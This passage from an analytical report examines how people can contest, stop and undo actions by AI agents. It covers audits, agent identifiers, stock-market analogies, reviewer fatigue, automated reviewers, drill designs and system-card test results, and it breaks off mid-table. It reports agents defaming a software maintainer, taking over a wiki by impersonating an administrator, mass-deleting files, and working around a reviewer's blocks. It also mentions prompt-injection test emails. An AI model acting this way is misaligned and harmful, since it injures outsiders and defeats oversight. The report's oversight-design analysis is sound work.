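The rows for checkpoints, independent checking and recovery each add up to 62 because the coder judged each category irrelevant to one document. The only document with a clear route for challenges was the general framework by Alfrink and colleagues, which does not describe an agent. Thirty documents clearly acknowledged effects on third parties, but few gave those people any procedure. An automatic word search found a similar pattern. Hit rates averaged 0.49 for terms about tools and traces and 0.11 for terms about checkpoints, rollback and appeals.

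The size of the gap depends heavily on the line between "clearly present" and "partial". The strict count is 40 for tool use and 1 for contestability, but including partial descriptions makes it 55 and 29. A second coder might have drawn the line elsewhere, and Shi and DiFranzo report no test of agreement. The selection also favours tool use, since documents were included only if they revealed a mechanism of that kind. A research paper about simulated flight bookings also has little reason to describe an appeal process, because it involves no real passengers.

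Shi and DiFranzo stress that the audit covers only what documents describe, so an airline may have an excellent complaints desk that no document in the sample mentions. An undocumented control can still work for the airline's own staff, but an outsider can hardly use a complaints route that nobody has made public.

### What an outsider needs

To contest the cancellation, the brother needs notice that an agent acted, an identifier for the action, the name of a responsible organisation, and a route to review. All four fit in a short message: "A booking agent acting for the person who booked your trip cancelled your seat on Sunday's 18:40 flight. If this is wrong, reply by 15:00 and we will hold the seat while a member of staff checks. Reference 7F3K." If the airline's name and telephone number are at the bottom, he can act within minutes.

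He needs the airline's name to know whom to ask, and without the reference the staff might have to search for him through a booking in his sister's name. Pinto's draft standard, described earlier, would attach much of this information to the action in advance.

The message doesn't need to include his sister's conversation with her agent. Shi and DiFranzo recommend separate views of the same record. The affected person would see only the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the responsible provider and the remedy. They also warn that a route for contesting an action can exclude people by requiring technical knowledge, fluency in the dominant language or an account with the provider.

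Giving notice can be difficult. The airline may not have the brother's email address. If an agent makes 300 edits a day to records shared by 40 people, notifying all of them of every edit would generate 12,000 notices a day, and people would soon stop reading them. It makes more sense to notify only the person whose record changed, and only about consequential actions.

Deployers may also prefer to keep quiet about what their agents did. Moody (2026) reports in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI apparently knew for months before disclosing that its agents had taken over an outsider's German-language wiki. Most of the 30 prominent agents that Staufer and colleagues examined had no mechanism for disclosing that they were AI and no way for others to verify their identity.

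### Agent identifiers and privacy

A user account is a poor substitute for an agent identifier. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) points out that accounts separate only the activities of different users. If the sister runs one agent for travel and another for shopping, both act under her name, and so would an intruder who hijacked one of them. An identifier for each running copy of an agent would let someone complain about that specific copy. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that access tokens, which let a program into an account without a password, can't link an agent's actions at one company to its actions at another, or a sub-agent to the agent that created it.

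An identifier that does link these actions also lets others build a profile of the user. If the sister's agent shows the same identifier to an airline, a clinic and a political charity, anyone who compares their records learns about her travel, health and politics. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes how an agent's attributes in separate fields, such as finance, could combine into a "total identity". It favours identifiers generated by cryptography, which need no central provider. They avoid giving one company control of the register, but don't by themselves stop others from linking the records.

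Companies that sell identity systems for agents often treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement and tie every agent to a verified person or organisation. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) challenges the assumption that accountability requires revealing identity. Some products go further than registration. Gizmodo reports that World, a company that verifies people by scanning their eyes, has launched a tool to confirm that a human is behind an agent's purchases. This might reassure a shop, but confirming that a person exists doesn't help an outsider contact them.

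*How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a compromise similar to a credit card system. An agent would need a registration to take economically significant actions, and businesses would have to check its credentials. A business would normally see only the registered entity, though investigators could find out who was behind it if they needed to. This protects the sister's privacy reasonably well, but the agent presents its credentials to the airline, not to her brother. The airline would have to keep the credentials and give him a reference that leads back to them.

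That reference could be a random number used only once. The brother could quote it in a complaint and the booking-agent company could match it to a user, but nobody else could use it to connect the sister's flights with her clinic visits. However, regulators looking for a pattern across many complaints would need the company's help.

Identifiers can also be stolen or imitated. Moody quotes a description of the wiki incident in which the agents copied an administrator's username but replaced one letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. People who check names by eye would probably miss the change, so software has to verify the names.

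Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that ordinary software design already addresses several worries about AI agents, arguably better than the law disciplines human agents. They point to the separation between a client, which makes requests, and a server, which answers them. In the brother's case, the airline's server could block the cancellation of another adult's seat until that adult confirms. The brother would then not need to appeal, provided the airline had anticipated this kind of case.

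### Where a complaint gets lost

Four parties contributed to the cancellation, and each can give the brother a plausible reason to try someone else.

| Party | What it controls | Why the complaint may stop there |
|---|---|---|
| The sister (delegating user) | The instruction | She never asked for the cancellation and saw only "extras removed" |
| The booking-agent company (deployer) | The agent's permissions and log | Its support form requires an account, which he does not have |
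| The airline (tool provider) | The booking | It received a valid request and kept no identifier for the agent |
| The model developer | The model | It cannot tell which of its many customers' requests led to the cancellation |

When a result comes from a chain of organisations, it may be unclear what someone is contesting and who has to respond. Balayn, Pi and colleagues (2024) call this the "many hands problem" in *From Stem to Stern*. Their paper is a workshop proposal, so it raises the question without testing an answer.

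Companies in the chain may also have incomplete information. According to Staufer and colleagues, HubSpot controls how its Breeze agents coordinate their work but may leave their design and configuration to customers and may see only part of how customers use them. Shi and DiFranzo describe a similar gap, in which a tool provider carries out a change without keeping the identifier an auditor would need.

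*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the law already contains many relevant duties but divides them by sector and role, so the task is to make them work across the whole chain. An American bill, S. 5051, would address part of that task. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the bill would have NIST, the US standards agency, identify or develop ways to verify an agent's identity, registration status and actions. The firm lists liability for an agent's mistakes as an open question.

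A practical rule would require the organisation that changed the record to accept the complaint and pass it on. The brother knows which airline he was flying with but may never have heard of the booking-agent company. The airline can also hold the seat, whoever was at fault. It might object that it did nothing wrong, but accepting a complaint need not mean paying for the mistake. Banks similarly investigate disputed card payments even when they did not cause the error.

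### The attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 an agent publicly attacked a man who had never chosen to deal with it. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The project requires every new contribution to involve a human who understands the code. When an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change, Shambaugh closed the request. The agent then researched him online and published a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and included invented details. Shambaugh described the attack in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026).

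Shambaugh got better notice than most outsiders do. He already knew that MJ Rathbun was an agent, and he could find the post and link to it. But he didn't know who was running the agent, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* still lists the deployer as unknown.

| Route | What came of it |
|---|---|
| The agent itself | It published an apology, but the attack stayed online |
| The makers of OpenClaw, the software it ran on | They had no central switch, because the program runs on users' own computers |
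| The model developers | The deployer switched between several, so none saw everything the agent did |
| GitHub, which hosted the agent's account and blog | Shambaugh asked it not to delete the account, to preserve a public record |
| The deployer | Came forward anonymously after six days; Shambaugh asked for a shutdown, and the account went inactive |
| A public reply | It worked "for now", in Shambaugh's view |

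Someone could have intervened much earlier. In a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh used GitHub activity data to work out that the agent published the attack eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity. The deployer had told the agent to answer comments by itself ("you respond, dont ask me"). After the attack, the deployer responded to reports of criticism only by telling the agent to "act more professional", and the agent kept running for six more days.

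According to The Decoder, the deployer claims not to have commissioned the post or read it before publication, but nobody can verify this. In the last post of his series on The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without the deployer's direction, a 20% chance that the deployer directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. In each of these scenarios, he needed someone to take the post down.

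Replying in public took skills and time that few people have. Shambaugh understood these agents and spent hours that day drafting his account. Even so, about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to the agent's blog, according to his second post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces.

A second error that week ended differently. The news site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. After he asked for a correction, the site retracted the article and admitted the error within days, and the reporter apologised. In both cases someone had published false material about him with the help of AI, but Ars Technica had a name, editors and a reputation to protect. The remedy was imperfect, because the vague retraction notice led some readers to doubt the original story as well.

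Shambaugh called for rules on identifying agents and tracing their owners, and for platforms to enforce them. GitHub already has some of what this would require. Its *Acceptable Use Policies* prohibit defamatory content, and its *Corporate Terms of Service* require a human to register each automated account, provide a valid email address and be responsible for the account's actions. If an agent's account meets those conditions, GitHub can contact the agent's deployer even when the victim cannot.

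A platform could therefore forward a complaint to that address and suspend the account if nobody replied within a day. The deployer could stay anonymous to the public, which matters because an angry crowd may punish the wrong person. Shambaugh found clues to the deployer's location and kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. A deployer who had stopped paying attention would have had to answer on the second day instead of the sixth, although someone determined to avoid responsibility could still open another account under a false name.

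## How do speed and autonomy change the ability to contest?

The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh was active for 59 hours, longer than one person could have watched it. As agents work faster and with less supervision, the override window gets shorter and agents take more actions than people can review. Later actions come to depend on a mistaken one before anyone challenges it. Supervisors who rarely need to step in also lose attention and skill. These problems need separate remedies. For example, holding every cancelled seat for an hour lengthens an airline's override window but doesn't give it more reviewers.

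The most obvious problem with a faster agent is that it leaves people less time to contest its decisions. In the earlier example, the traveller needed eight minutes to get a clerk to hold her seat, and the airline resold it after eleven. If a faster agent had resold it after one minute, she would have lost it, even though she and the clerk reacted just as quickly.

### More actions than reviewers

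Suppose agents take *λ* consequential actions an hour and people can review *c* an hour. When *λ* is greater than *c*, people can review at most *c*/*λ* of the actions, and the backlog grows by *λ* − *c* every hour.

Suppose an airline's agents take 600 consequential actions an hour, and 4% of those actions are mistakes. Five employees review the actions at five minutes each, so together they can review 60 an hour. The table shows what happens if the agents work ten times slower or ten times faster with the same error rate.

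| Actions an hour | Share reviewed | Backlog after eight hours | Mistakes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 0 | 2.4 |
| 600 | 10% | 4,320 | 24 |
| 6,000 | 1% | 47,520 | 240 |

At 600 actions an hour, clearing one day's backlog would take the same five people another 72 hours, with the agents switched off.

The order of review matters too. Suppose each action has an override window of eleven minutes, and the employees start with the oldest. Ten actions arrive for every one they finish, so an action taken *t* minutes into the day waits about 9*t* minutes. Since the review itself takes five minutes, it ends in time only if the wait is under six. Only actions taken in roughly the first 40 seconds of the day meet that limit, and the employees finish reviewing all later ones too late. If they always took the newest action instead, they would still review only one in ten but would finish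 each review in time.

Appeals need fewer reviewers, because staff look only at the actions people complain about. At 600 actions an hour, the five employees could handle a complaint about every mistake. At 6,000, they would fall behind even if people complained about only a third of the mistakes, because the desk would receive 80 complaints an hour and could answer 60.

### How one mistake spreads

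Suppose an agent wrongly decides that a flight is overbooked and moves a passenger to the next one. That passenger takes the last seat there, so the agent moves somebody else, and then changes both passengers' connections. The longer the airline takes to notice the mistake, the more changes it has to reverse.

The cost of reversing a mistake rises faster when the actions that follow from it cause further actions. In the table, each reversal costs $5. In the middle column, only the original mistake leads to further actions, one every ten minutes. In the last column, every action that depends on the mistake also leads to another every ten minutes, so the total doubles each time.

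| Delay before anyone challenges the mistake | Only the original mistake spreads | Dependent actions spread too |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 actions, $10 | 2 actions, $10 |
| 30 minutes | 4 actions, $20 | 8 actions, $40 |
| 1 hour | 7 actions, $35 | 64 actions, $320 |
| 2 hours | 13 actions, $65 | 4,096 actions, $20,480 |

If the total doubles every *d* minutes, a delay of *t* minutes leaves 2^(*t*/*d*) actions to reverse. An agent working twice as fast would halve *d*, so a one-hour delay would cost as much as a two-hour delay does in the table. In practice, the doubling stops when the chain runs out of connected bookings, but the flat $5 is optimistic because some later actions will involve people who have already relied on them.

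### Two failures in the stock market

The best-documented cases of automated mistakes spreading faster than people can react come from stock exchanges. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the prices of many American shares collapsed and recovered within minutes. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Clearly erroneous’ trades to be canceled after some stocks dive to pennies* (2010) reports that shares in the brewer Boston Beer fell from $56 to as little as one cent and ended the day at $55.82.

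Later that day, exchanges announced they would cancel trades from a 20-minute period if the price was at least 60% away from its 2:40 p.m. level. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, this covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, but many other trades at very low prices stood.

The exchanges chose the 60% threshold after the event, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010) found that their unclear way of choosing it added to the confusion. Someone who had sold a share that normally cost $50 for $19 would get it back, while someone who had sold it for $21 would lose $29 and have no remedy.

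Cancellation could also hurt people who had already acted on a trade. Suppose a trader bought 1,000 of these shares at $15 and sold them a few minutes later at $30, making $15,000. The exchange cancels the purchase, which was 70% below the normal price, but not the sale, which was 40% below. Once the price is back at $50, the trader has to spend $50,000 on shares to deliver to a buyer who paid $30,000, so the profit becomes a $20,000 loss. Four commenters to the SEC worried about this risk and wanted exchanges to correct the price and let the trade stand. In the terms used for agents, they preferred compensation to rollback once somebody had relied on an action.

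In September 2010 the SEC approved fixed thresholds for canceling trades in many situations. When an event affected 20 or more securities, for example, exchanges would generally cancel trades at least 30% away from a reference price.

The new rules were in force on 1 August 2012, when software at the brokerage Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) puts the company's loss at over $460 million. A technician had forgotten to copy new code to one of eight servers. Years earlier, engineers had moved the function that detected when an order was complete, so the old code on that server kept sending orders.

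Knight's staff had several chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails mentioning the error, but the company had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position growing in an account with a $2 million limit. Exceeding the limit did not trigger an automatic stop, and the monitoring screen didn't show the limit. If the position grew steadily to its final $6.65 billion, it would have passed the limit in less than a second. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which spread the fault to those servers.

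Knight could undo very little of this. The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, where the price had moved at least 30% from the opening, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms' shares* (2012). The 2010 rules let exchanges depart from the fixed thresholds when an exchange's own system malfunctioned, but not when a customer's did. The people who had traded with Knight therefore mostly kept their trades, and Knight bore the losses. The law firm CMS (2012) quotes Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, as saying that the clear cancellation rules and automatic trading pauses helped limit the impact.

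### Pauses instead of cancellations

During the flash crash, one market did have an automatic pause, which stopped trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds at 2:45 p.m. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause but could not trade (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). CME Group, which runs the exchange, testified that the future then stopped falling while the stock market continued its steep decline, and it credited the pause with helping the recovery. CME had an interest in saying so, and a single episode can't establish the cause, but the timing is consistent with its account.

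American exchanges now use a similar mechanism for individual shares. According to the SEC, software prevents trades outside a band around the average price of the previous five minutes. If that average is $50 and the band is 5%, nobody can trade below $47.50 or above $52.50. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

In the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), Nasdaq argued that these bands could offer "superior protection" because they prevent bad trades. It proposed to largely end after-the-fact reviews during market hours, keeping them mainly for trades the bands don't cover and for technical failures.

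The remaining reviews are quick. One exchange's rules, filed with the SEC, require a request within 30 minutes of the trade, and Nasdaq (2022) generally decides within 30 minutes of a complaint. Fast review leaves less room for appeal. Under FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, nobody can appeal a decision that FINRA, which oversees American brokers, makes jointly with an exchange. An earlier rule, FINRA's *11890. Clearly Erroneous Transactions*, allowed appeals, but the decision stayed in force while an appeal was pending. Professional traders can watch their orders and meet these deadlines, but an airline that copied the deadlines would shut out many of the people its agent affects, such as travellers who are asleep or on a plane.

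### What carries over to agents

The most useful lesson from Knight is to put automatic limits outside the system that might fail. The SEC criticised the company for having no control that compared the orders leaving its software with those entering it. An airline could similarly compare the number of cancellations its agent makes with the number customers request.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that a kill-switch works only if someone can specify in advance what should trigger it, which is often impossible for agents in unfamiliar situations. Knight's case suggests that this is too pessimistic about some failures. Someone could have decided in advance that 212 orders should not produce millions of trades, without foreseeing the forgotten server. But the criticism holds for isolated mistakes such as the traveller's cancellation, which looked like hundreds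 of correct ones and, unlike a share price of one cent, was not obviously wrong.

Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that a rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to. Exchanges could use prices from 2:40 p.m. as that state because they shared a record of trades and followed rules approved by a single regulator. Agents often work across organisations that have no shared record or common rules. If the traveller's own agent responds to the cancellation by changing her hotel and train, no authority can restore all three bookings. Friday's last seat is also harder to replace than shares or money.

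Even stopping an agent can cause harm. Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require a way to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state", and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this is always feasible. If an agent rebooking a passenger cancels her old flight before booking the new one, stopping it between the two steps leaves her without a flight. When an exchange pauses trading, by contrast, traders keep what they already owned.

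Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design oversight measures but does not clearly require deployers to use them. Deployers have a reason not to, because oversight costs money and reduces the benefit of an autonomous agent.

### Tired supervisors and lost skills

Adding reviewers helps only if they can still recognise a mistake. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising AI wears down the abilities that supervision requires. Their position paper presents no new data, and much of the research they cite predates agents or concerns other kinds of AI.

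| Problem | Evidence from agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Approval fatigue: people stop reading what they approve | Accounts from companies and users, including Anthropic | Research on boredom in people supervising several unmanned vehicles |
| Automation bias: people accept suggestions that are wrong | A study of experienced developers, who assumed that an agent would follow its stated plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests | Research on decision aids, some of it from 2004 |
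| Loss of awareness: people no longer know what the system is doing | The same study, in which developers became distant from the code they had to review | Research on automation from 1995 |
| Loss of skill: people can no longer do the task themselves | Mostly personal accounts | An observational study of doctors using AI in colonoscopies, and research on people writing essays with chatbots |

The evidence that people supervising agents become fatigued and misplace their trust is therefore fairly direct, while the argument that they suffer a lasting loss of skill relies more on analogy. The analogy is plausible because, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. An airline clerk who rebooks 40 passengers a day knows the fare rules. After a year of approving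 an agent's rebookings, she may have forgotten some of them, and a colleague who joined during that year may never have learned them.

Fatigue can also make review statistics look better. Suppose the five employees catch 80% of the mistakes they see when they spend five minutes on each action. If they review 10% of actions, they catch 8% of all mistakes. As they tire, they spend one minute on each action and catch only 10% of the mistakes they see. They now review half of all actions but catch 5% of all mistakes. A manager who tracked only the share of actions reviewed would think oversight had improved fivefold.

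Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success when training an agent, approvals from tired people may teach it to write confident, simple plans that are easy to approve without careful review. They do not show that this has happened.

Their remedies include breaks, rotating people between tasks, regular practice without AI, planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and having people record their own decision before they see the system's. In the traveller's case, a clerk who read "so please cancel it" without knowing the agent's interpretation would have a better chance of noticing that "it" was the bag. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that early evidence suggests people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

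### Delays, limits and samples

A deployer can also reduce the number of actions that need a person's attention. Suppose 5% of the airline's 600 hourly actions are hard to reverse. If the agents hold these 30 actions for fifteen minutes, the five employees can review all of them before they take effect, using half their time. However, a cheap fare may disappear while the agent waits to buy it. The delay also achieves nothing if nobody is there to review the action, as on a Sunday night, and it goes ahead automatically when the time runs out, so for the most serious actions the agent should wait until someone answers.

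The employees can spend the other half of their time on a random sample of the remaining actions. If 1% of these are mistakes and the reviewers recognise every mistake they see, then by checking 30 actions an hour they have a 26% chance of finding at least one mistake in the first hour and a 91% chance over an eight-hour day. Sampling is therefore a good way to learn that an agent has a fault, but a poor way to help the people affected, because the sample would include only two or three of the roughly 46 such mistakes the agents would make that day.

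Rate limits work best against runaway errors. With a limit of 20 deletions a minute, the agent that allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds would have deleted about 34. A limit doesn't prevent a single wrong cancellation. If the airline sets it low enough for people to review everything, it loses most of the benefit of a fast agent. A more practical version, closer to the trading bands, would let the agent work at its normal pace and pause it when cancellations rose to, say, three times the usual rate. The threshold would need to allow for storms and strikes, when many passengers want cancellations.

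### Can another AI do the reviewing?

Software can check every action before the override window closes, and it doesn't get tired. Cursor, whose coding agent wiped PocketOS's database, now turns on an automated reviewer called Auto-review by default for new users. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that a small model examines each action before it runs and can open files to see what a command would do. The model checks whether the user's request justifies the action, and it applies a stricter standard when more is at stake. If the model blocks the action, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent often finds another way without asking the user.

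Most actions don't reach this reviewer because a list of permitted commands or an isolated environment already covers them. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. For some business customers, roughly 40% of actions had previously been blocked. Fewer interruptions should reduce approval fatigue, but they don't show that the reviewer is accurate. Gomes and McPeak don't report how many harmful actions it lets through.

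The reviewer was tested on 6,122 labelled examples from in-house developers' work, along with invented dangerous cases, since real ones were rare. The same case was also run several times. If the reviewer allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, this was taken as a sign that its instructions were unclear.

A reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both use the same model. Suppose an airline's agent misreads 2% of messages and a second model misses 10% of those errors. If the two models' errors are independent, 0.2% of messages result in an uncaught mistake. But if half of the agent's errors come from wording that the reviewer always misreads in the same way, the reviewer misses all of that half and 10% of the rest, or 55% in total. Uncaught mistakes then rise to 1.1% of messages, more than five times as many.

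Using another company's model as the reviewer may help, although models trained on similar text could still share some errors. Giving the reviewer information the agent didn't have might help more. A reviewer given only the traveller's message can easily repeat the agent's mistake, but if it also has a record of the hotel she just booked at her destination, it has evidence that the agent may be wrong. An airline can measure shared errors by giving both models the same ambiguous messages and counting how many both get wrong.

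An automated reviewer doesn't replace an appeal, either. It checks the action against what the user asked for, but the action can also affect people who made no request, such as the brother whose sister's agent cancelled his seat.

### Do better agents need fewer challenges?

One can reasonably argue that these problems will shrink as agents improve. A capable agent makes fewer mistakes and can recognise and ask about ambiguous requests. Claude Code already asks more often when a task is complex. Perez found that people or safeguards stopped autonomous systems more often than simple tools, so more autonomy does not always mean less intervention. On this view, the airline should spend its money on a better agent instead of more reviewers.

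Mitchell and colleagues argue against expecting users to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts and the person has to follow its plan as it unfolds. They also argue against expecting better-aligned models to make supervision unnecessary, because that relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They cite research in which training models to reason better also made them invent or misuse tools more often. That finding may not hold for newer models.

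Much depends on how many more actions people give to a better agent. If the airline's error rate falls from 4% to 0.4% and its agents still take 600 actions an hour, mistakes fall from 24 an hour to about two, and the opposing case is right. If the airline also lets the agents take 6,000 actions an hour, there are still 24 mistakes an hour, which the appeals desk could still handle. But reviewers checking 60 random actions an hour would find a mistake about once every four hours, down from more than two an hour, and people find it hard to stay alert for something so rare. If the agents asked for help with 1% of their actions, answering them at five minutes each would take up all the reviewers' time.

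Greater accuracy could also make the remaining mistakes harder to contest. If an agent is right 996 times in 1,000, a clerk has good reason to believe its log over a passenger's word, and the four passengers it wronged will need stronger evidence than they would against a less accurate agent.

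## How can a deployed agent be tested for contestability and override capacity?

An airline can test whether staff tend to believe an accurate agent's log over a passenger's word by planting a mistake and then complaining about it. It can't discover this from the log alone. Because the testers know what really happened, they can check whether each later step gets it right.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) argues for evaluating the whole configured system, not just the model, and for giving affected people separate channels for notice, challenges and remedies. An airline's drills therefore have to include its night staff, its booking system and people who have never used the agent.

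Few companies seem to run such drills. Faye (2026), in *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan*, reports on a survey of 25 technology and security leaders by theCUBE Research. Nineteen had agents in production, and none of these let agents take high-risk actions without human involvement. But only four of the 25 had tested an AI or agent incident, and eleven acknowledged gaps in their ability to reconstruct what an agent had done across systems. The sample is tiny, but companies may find it easier to add an approval step than to rehearse a failure.

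### Stopping the agent mid-task

An airline could test its stop control as follows:

1. Give the agent a long job on dummy bookings, such as changing 500 meals, with its usual permissions and speed.
2. At a random moment, tell the person on duty to stop it with whatever control they would have in a real emergency.
3. Count the changes that take effect after the person uses the control. Take the count from the booking system, since the agent's log may omit work it has already passed to other programs.
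4. Keep counting for a day, to catch retries and scheduled jobs.
5. Look for half-finished changes, such as a booking with no meal at all.

If the agent makes two changes a second and takes five seconds to stop, ten changes take effect after the stop command. If it has also passed 30 emails to a mailing service, which sends them anyway, the total is 40 actions.

Testers should repeat the drill from a phone, with several agents running, and on a Sunday night. Summer Yue could stop her email agent only from the computer hosting it.

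This drill measures only the time needed to halt the agent, because the testers tell the person when to act. The airline needs an unannounced drill to also measure how long the person takes to notice a problem and decide to halt the agent.

### Restoring what a wrong action changed

1. Create a dummy booking and record its seat, fare, meal and contact details.
2. Cancel it through the agent's own access, without telling the staff.
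3. A few minutes later, make a legitimate change to the same customer's record, such as a new phone number.
4. Record when somebody notices the cancellation, and how.
5. Stop the clock when every detail is as it should be, including the new phone number. Someone who did not make the repair should check.

The result is the number of minutes from the wrong action until the booking is fully restored. If nobody notices the error within a week, the testers repair the booking themselves and record it as never restored.

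Disaster recovery, the practice of getting computer systems running again after a fire or a failed disk, offers two useful targets. A recovery-time objective is the longest an organisation is prepared to go without a service after a failure. A recovery-point objective is how much recent data it is prepared to lose, measured as a period of time. If a shop sets these at four hours and one hour, it has to reopen its website within four hours of a failure and recover every order placed more than an hour before the failure, so it needs a backup at least once an hour.

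An airline can set a recovery-time objective for each type of agent action, but it should measure recovery time from the mistaken action, not from when somebody notices it. The objective also has to be shorter than the time the airline has to undo the action. If the airline holds cancelled seats for an hour, the objective for cancellations has to be less than an hour.

The recovery-point objective has to account for other people's work. If staff and customers make 600 changes an hour, restoring a copy of the database from 15 minutes ago erases about 150 changes, nearly all of them correct. An airline that can repair a single booking could aim to lose none of the correct changes.

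Setting objectives doesn't show that anyone can meet them. Faye quotes Dave Vellante, chief analyst at theCUBE Research, who recalls companies that tested switching to a backup system but never tested switching back.

### Filing test appeals

1. Write 120 complaints, 60 justified and 60 unjustified. Two people should agree on the right answer to each before anyone files it.
2. Have testers file them through the public channels. Some should have an account and others none. Some should phone, write in a second language or complain for a relative.
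3. Record whether each tester received notice of the agent's action, when it arrived, and whether it explained how to object.
4. Record the time from filing to decision, and keep the appeals that nobody answers.
5. Compare each decision with the agreed answer.
6. Check what the tester actually gets back.

The test includes unjustified appeals because a desk that granted every appeal would decide all the justified ones correctly. Suppose the desk grants 54 of the 60 justified appeals and 24 of the 60 unjustified ones. It decides 90% of the justified appeals correctly, but only 60% of the unjustified ones. An ordinary reversal rate can't be split into these two accuracy rates, because nobody knows in advance which real appeals are justified.

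To test whether reviewers trust the log too much, testers can give some justified cases a tidy log entry, such as "customer requested cancellation", and leave the original message about the bag where a careful reviewer would find it.

### What to count, and for whom

| Measure | Unit | Denominator | People it must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions after a stop | Actions per drill | All stop drills, including those where the control failed | Everyone who may have to stop the agent, including night staff and users on phones |
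| Restoration time | Minutes from the wrong action | All planted mistakes, including those never restored | The person whose record changed and anyone who has relied on it since |
| Notice | Share who receive a clear notice while they can still act | Everyone a planted mistake affects | People with no account, and those whose booking somebody else made |
| Time to decision | Hours from filing | All test appeals, including unanswered ones | People who phone, need a translation or have a helper |
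| Correctness | Share decided correctly | Justified and unjustified appeals, counted separately | The same people |
| Remedy | Share who get back what they lost | All justified appeals, including those wrongly refused | The person who appealed and anyone the remedy might harm |

Companies often summarise restoration times with the median, the value in the middle, which hides the worst cases. Suppose two airlines each plant 100 mistaken cancellations. Airline A restores 60 bookings in four minutes and 25 in 40 minutes, and never restores the other 15. Airline B restores 60 in ten minutes and 40 in 20 minutes. Airline A has the better median, four minutes against ten. But if both airlines hold cancelled seats for half an hour, Airline B saves every seat and Airline A loses 40. The share restored before the deadline, along with the number never restored, is a much better measure.

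A single total can also hide poor results for one type of action or one group of people. If an airline restores 99% of 900 wrong seat changes and 40% of 100 wrong cancellations, its overall rate is 93%. If 95% of people with accounts and 20% of people without them receive a clear notice, a test in which 90% of testers have accounts gives an overall rate of 87.5%. The airline should report each type of action and each group separately, starting with the people least able to complain.

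### What does a clean result prove?

If a stop control works in all 30 drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as 10%. By the "rule of three", the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* when *n* independent trials produce no failures.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. At any higher failure rate, the testers would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

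For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, also covers "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. OpenAI gave these agents misleading notifications that encouraged inappropriate actions and found no misaligned behaviour in 151 tasks. That result puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/151, or 2%. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, OpenAI would need about 3,000 tasks without a failure.

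The trials also have to be independent. In another test, OpenAI ran the agents 100 times and sent them 500 emails in each run, including 166 designed to trick them into unauthorised actions. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. If each attack counts as an independent trial, the upper bound is 0.018%. But if success depends mainly on something that all the emails in a run share, such as the agent's configuration, there were effectively only 100 trials and the bound is 3%.

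The same caution applies to an airline that runs ten scenarios 30 times each, because it may have learned about only ten situations from its 300 results. The bound also applies only to the kinds of case tested. The rule no longer holds once a failure occurs, and after one failure the upper bound is about 4.7/*n*.

### What developers already measure

Developers test some of an agent's behaviour before it acts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports how well its models ask users for confirmation when operating a computer. OpenAI gives the model a written policy on when to ask. The largest model, Sol, scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for confirmations in general.

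The same card reports a test for accidental destruction, in which OpenAI planted users' changes and data in a task and checked whether the model could finish without overwriting them. Sol avoided overwriting them in 83% of cases, but it also completed the task correctly in only 44%. The combined figure matters because an agent can avoid overwriting data by doing nothing.

For Astra, OpenAI built simulated workplaces with email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales software. It made the tasks difficult by including ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. The table gives the percentage of unwanted outcomes with and without the confirmation policy, which is on by default.

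| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
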